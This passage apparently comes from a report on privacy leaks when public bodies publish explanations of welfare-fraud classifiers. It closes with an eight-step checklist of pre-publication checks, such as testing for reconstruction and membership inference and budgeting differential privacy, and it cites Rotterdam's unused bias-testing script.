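Access control closes many of the leaks that query limits miss. Storage controls such as encryption and deletion dates protect the reports an organisation keeps, and similar rules can limit what an auditor sees. But access control does not stop an adversary who is entitled to query the classifier, such as the employer using the charity's public website, from doing so or from computing his own explanations. It also has no effect on a file that is already public. An applicant who gives her letter to a landlord breaks no rule, so the organisation can protect her only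 by putting less in the letter.

### Checks before publishing

A body about to publish should start with the checks that need no experiment, because they would have been enough to find the worst leak in Rotterdam. It should make any irreversible release last.

1. **Open the files and look for records.** The people who check a chart or a model file need to read what the file contains as well as what it displays. They should also look for stored training rows and for leaves that describe only one or two people.

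2. **List everyone whose data affects the release.** This includes people in the training data, people in any test or reference dataset, people who receive explanations, and people to whom a published rule applies. For each group, the body should write down who could obtain the release and what they might already know.

3. **Remove whatever the readers do not need.** An overseer checking for discrimination needs error rates for large groups and rarely needs rows. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs the few inputs that decided it. A short register entry like DWP's will often pass at this point.

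4. **Try to calculate the missing figures.** Someone should take the published totals and ratios, last year's report and anything published elsewhere, and see whether subtraction recovers a small group or a single person. If it does, the body can merge categories, withhold a second figure or add noise, but it should not secretly alter the decision rule it publishes.

5. **Attack the whole release twice.** The testers should run the best available attack with the explanation and again without it, to measure the added risk. If they report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they need about 10,000 non-members, which would produce only ten false alarms. They should also report results separately for unusual people.

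6. **Match each remaining leak to a safeguard that covers its route.** If the body uses differential privacy, it should add up ε over every report it plans to make from the same records, including next year's. It should then publish ε, the method and the list of people the guarantee does not cover.

7. **Start with the most limited release.** A body can give an auditor access before it publishes anything, and it can close an online service if a new attack appears. It cannot withdraw a model file that people have downloaded, so it should publish one only if the limited release has not answered the readers' questions.

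8. **Record who ran each check and what they found.** Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether its model flagged people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status too often. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city's handbook never mentioned the script, and the city confirmed that it had not used it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that France's social security agency, CNAF, had never audited its own model for bias. A privacy check can go unused in the same way, so the body should publish the record of its checks along with the report.
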